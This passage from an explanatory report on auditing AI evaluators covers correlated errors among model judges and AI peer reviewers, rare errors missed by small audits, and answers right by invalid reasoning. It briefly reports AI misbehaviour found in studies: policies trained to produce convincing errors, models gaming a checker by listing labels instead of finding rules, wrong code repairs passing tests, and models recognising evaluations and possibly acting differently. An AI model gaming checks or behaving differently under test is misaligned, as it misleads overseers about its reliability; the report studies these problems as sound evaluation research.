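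Labels from old tasks don't help, because ratings may relate to correctness differently on the new task. An auditor can assume the relationship is the same, but can only test this by checking some answers. For example, the policy trained to make more convincing errors received ratings like those of a policy that was 81% correct, when only 50% of its outputs were correct.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that calibration usually fails to carry over. Afrin and Shihab's recalibration experiments showed that just sixteen new labels can help a lot, but formal guarantees need far more. Afrin and Shihab built a test that uses labels on both tasks to prove that an old correction no longer works. In simulations with 1,024 labels per task, it detected only 13% of the corrections that had failed. Where no expert can mark the task, even sixteen labels are unavailable, and any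 claim of good calibration depends on an assumption.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Auditors without an answer key often use labels from another model or a panel of models. If the labeller makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, the auditors will count those mistakes as correct judgments.

The invented evaluator with the five-level scale originally rated 120 outputs at 90%, of which 84 were correct and 36 wrong. Suppose the labeller mistakes 20 of the 200 wrong outputs for correct ones. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's, about 4 of them fall among the 36, and 73% of the outputs rated 90% appear to be correct. If all 20 fall among the 36, 87% appear to be correct. The evaluator then appears overconfident by only about 3 points at this level instead of 20, and its high-confidence false-positive rate appears to be 9% instead of 18%.

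Models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The estimate that nine judges are worth about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges, from seven model families, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

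effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with similar individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some pairs were ambiguous, so the majority label may not always have been the only reasonable answer. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes on RewardBench, which has definite labels.

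Using more accurate models doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so more independent votes don't always make a panel more accurate.

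Models might fail together just because some questions are hard. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found a median agreement of 0.498 before adjusting for difficulty and a correlation of −0.018 after. Kohli, who measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. The results may differ because of how difficulty was measured. Zinner's kind of adjustment estimates it from the models' own answers, so a blind spot they all share can count as a difficult question. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on a unanimous verdict that is wrong.

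*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026) found the same problem in scientific peer review. The researchers had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and compared their reviews with the original human ones. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Discussion made the models agree more with one another but didn't remove the shared errors. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

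*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes another test, in which nine models decided whether to accept papers submitted to conferences. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make their decisions.

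Human reviewers are also a questionable standard of accuracy. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Some of what looks like AI error in the conference study may therefore be human error, and the study's main count of missed weaknesses does not credit the models for problems that only they noticed. Even if AI reviews are better, they can still be too similar to one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

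*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports more varied results. Six AI reviewing systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlations between the errors they caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. By the formula above, the six systems would be equivalent to between 1.6 and 3 independent reviewers, although the paper calls them heterogeneous.

Human labellers may become less of a safeguard. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content since language models arrived. If labellers consult the models that auditors are testing, their labels may contain those models' errors.

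Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the judges' shared mistakes before relying on their votes. This works if the labels come from a source with different weaknesses, such as an experiment or a program's actual behaviour. The experiments in which policies misled the reference judge showed that a stronger model doesn't necessarily have different weaknesses.

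### Errors the audit never sees

An error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only a 4% chance of appearing in an audit of 400. An auditor would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one example is too few to estimate how often the evaluator accepts that error. The usual error rates also weight every error equally, whether it is a misspelt name or a deleted database.

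Deliberately searching for errors can find some that random sampling would miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. An automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Such a search shows that a checker can accept a wrong output, but not how often an ordinary policy would produce one. It also covers only the kinds of error the attacker can find.

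Even a large audit can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

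It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another study, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. Most of this research concerns safety-related behaviour, not whether a model makes different mistakes in mathematics or code when it recognises a test.

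A policy may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The best protection is to take the audit set from ordinary work the policy has already completed, where it saw no sign of a test. But developers can't do this before anyone has used the policy, which is when they most need to know whether they can trust the evaluator.

### Confidence in words and in action

These measurements cannot show how people act on their confidence. Of two people who rate an output 70%, one may look for a second opinion and the other may use it immediately. If the invented evaluator uses everything rated 70% or more, 60 wrong outputs get through, compared with 36 if the evaluator uses only those rated 90%. In the film experiments, paid participants kept guessing even though their average confidence was well below 50%, the level at which guessing would pay.

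An auditor can measure what people do by offering checks at a price. If using a wrong output costs $10 and a reliable check costs $1, skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 10%. Someone who says they are 70% sure the output is right but skips the check is acting as if they were at least 90% sure. Laziness, time pressure or a taste for risk could also explain this choice, so it doesn't measure belief alone. The choice does predict which errors will get through, provided the audit gives people the same time and incentives as their ordinary work.

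Checking doesn't always make people more cautious. In one of the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Everyone had the chance to do research, so the experiment doesn't show how much their confidence would have risen without it. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that people who look something up will catch an error, and needs to record each person's final decision and compare it with the gold label.

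The action taken on a model evaluator's rating usually depends on a threshold developers have set. If that threshold stays the same, better ratings can still lead to worse decisions, as in Afrin and Shihab's experiments.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 16/65 into 1/5. Because 1/4 matches the answer key, an evaluator that accepted it with 90% confidence would look well calibrated.

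Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached by an invalid method is a false positive if the aim is to reward valid reasoning. The invented evaluator rated 120 outputs at 90%, and 84 of them were correct. Suppose 20 of those 84 used an invalid method. Then only 64 of the 120, or 53%, are both correct and sound, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 37. The evaluator's ratings are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to decide what the gold label should mean before measuring the gap.

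Training can make this problem worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models had to find a logical rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answers gave the right labels. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Auditors can label each step of the model's reasoning, or apply its method to a problem with different details and see whether it still works. Labelling steps takes more work and expertise, while testing on new problems finds only the faults that the changed details expose. These checks matter to a scientist who plans to reuse the method, but may not matter to someone who needs only a single number.

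### What disagreement can and cannot replace

Disagreement between evaluators reveals some errors without any gold labels. If two evaluators give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of outputs, their error rates must average at least 10%. The average could be much higher, because both could be wrong about every output on which they agree.

Disagreement among judges is also a useful guide to which outputs experts should check first, but it cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's main experiment, the majority verdict was right on 63.1% of the pairs where at least one of the nine judges disagreed, and on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where all nine agreed. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent. About 29 of them (9.1%) were wrong, and experts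 who reviewed only the disputed pairs would have missed them all. Finding such errors requires independent labels for a random sample of the unanimous pairs, as in the recheck of an audit set.
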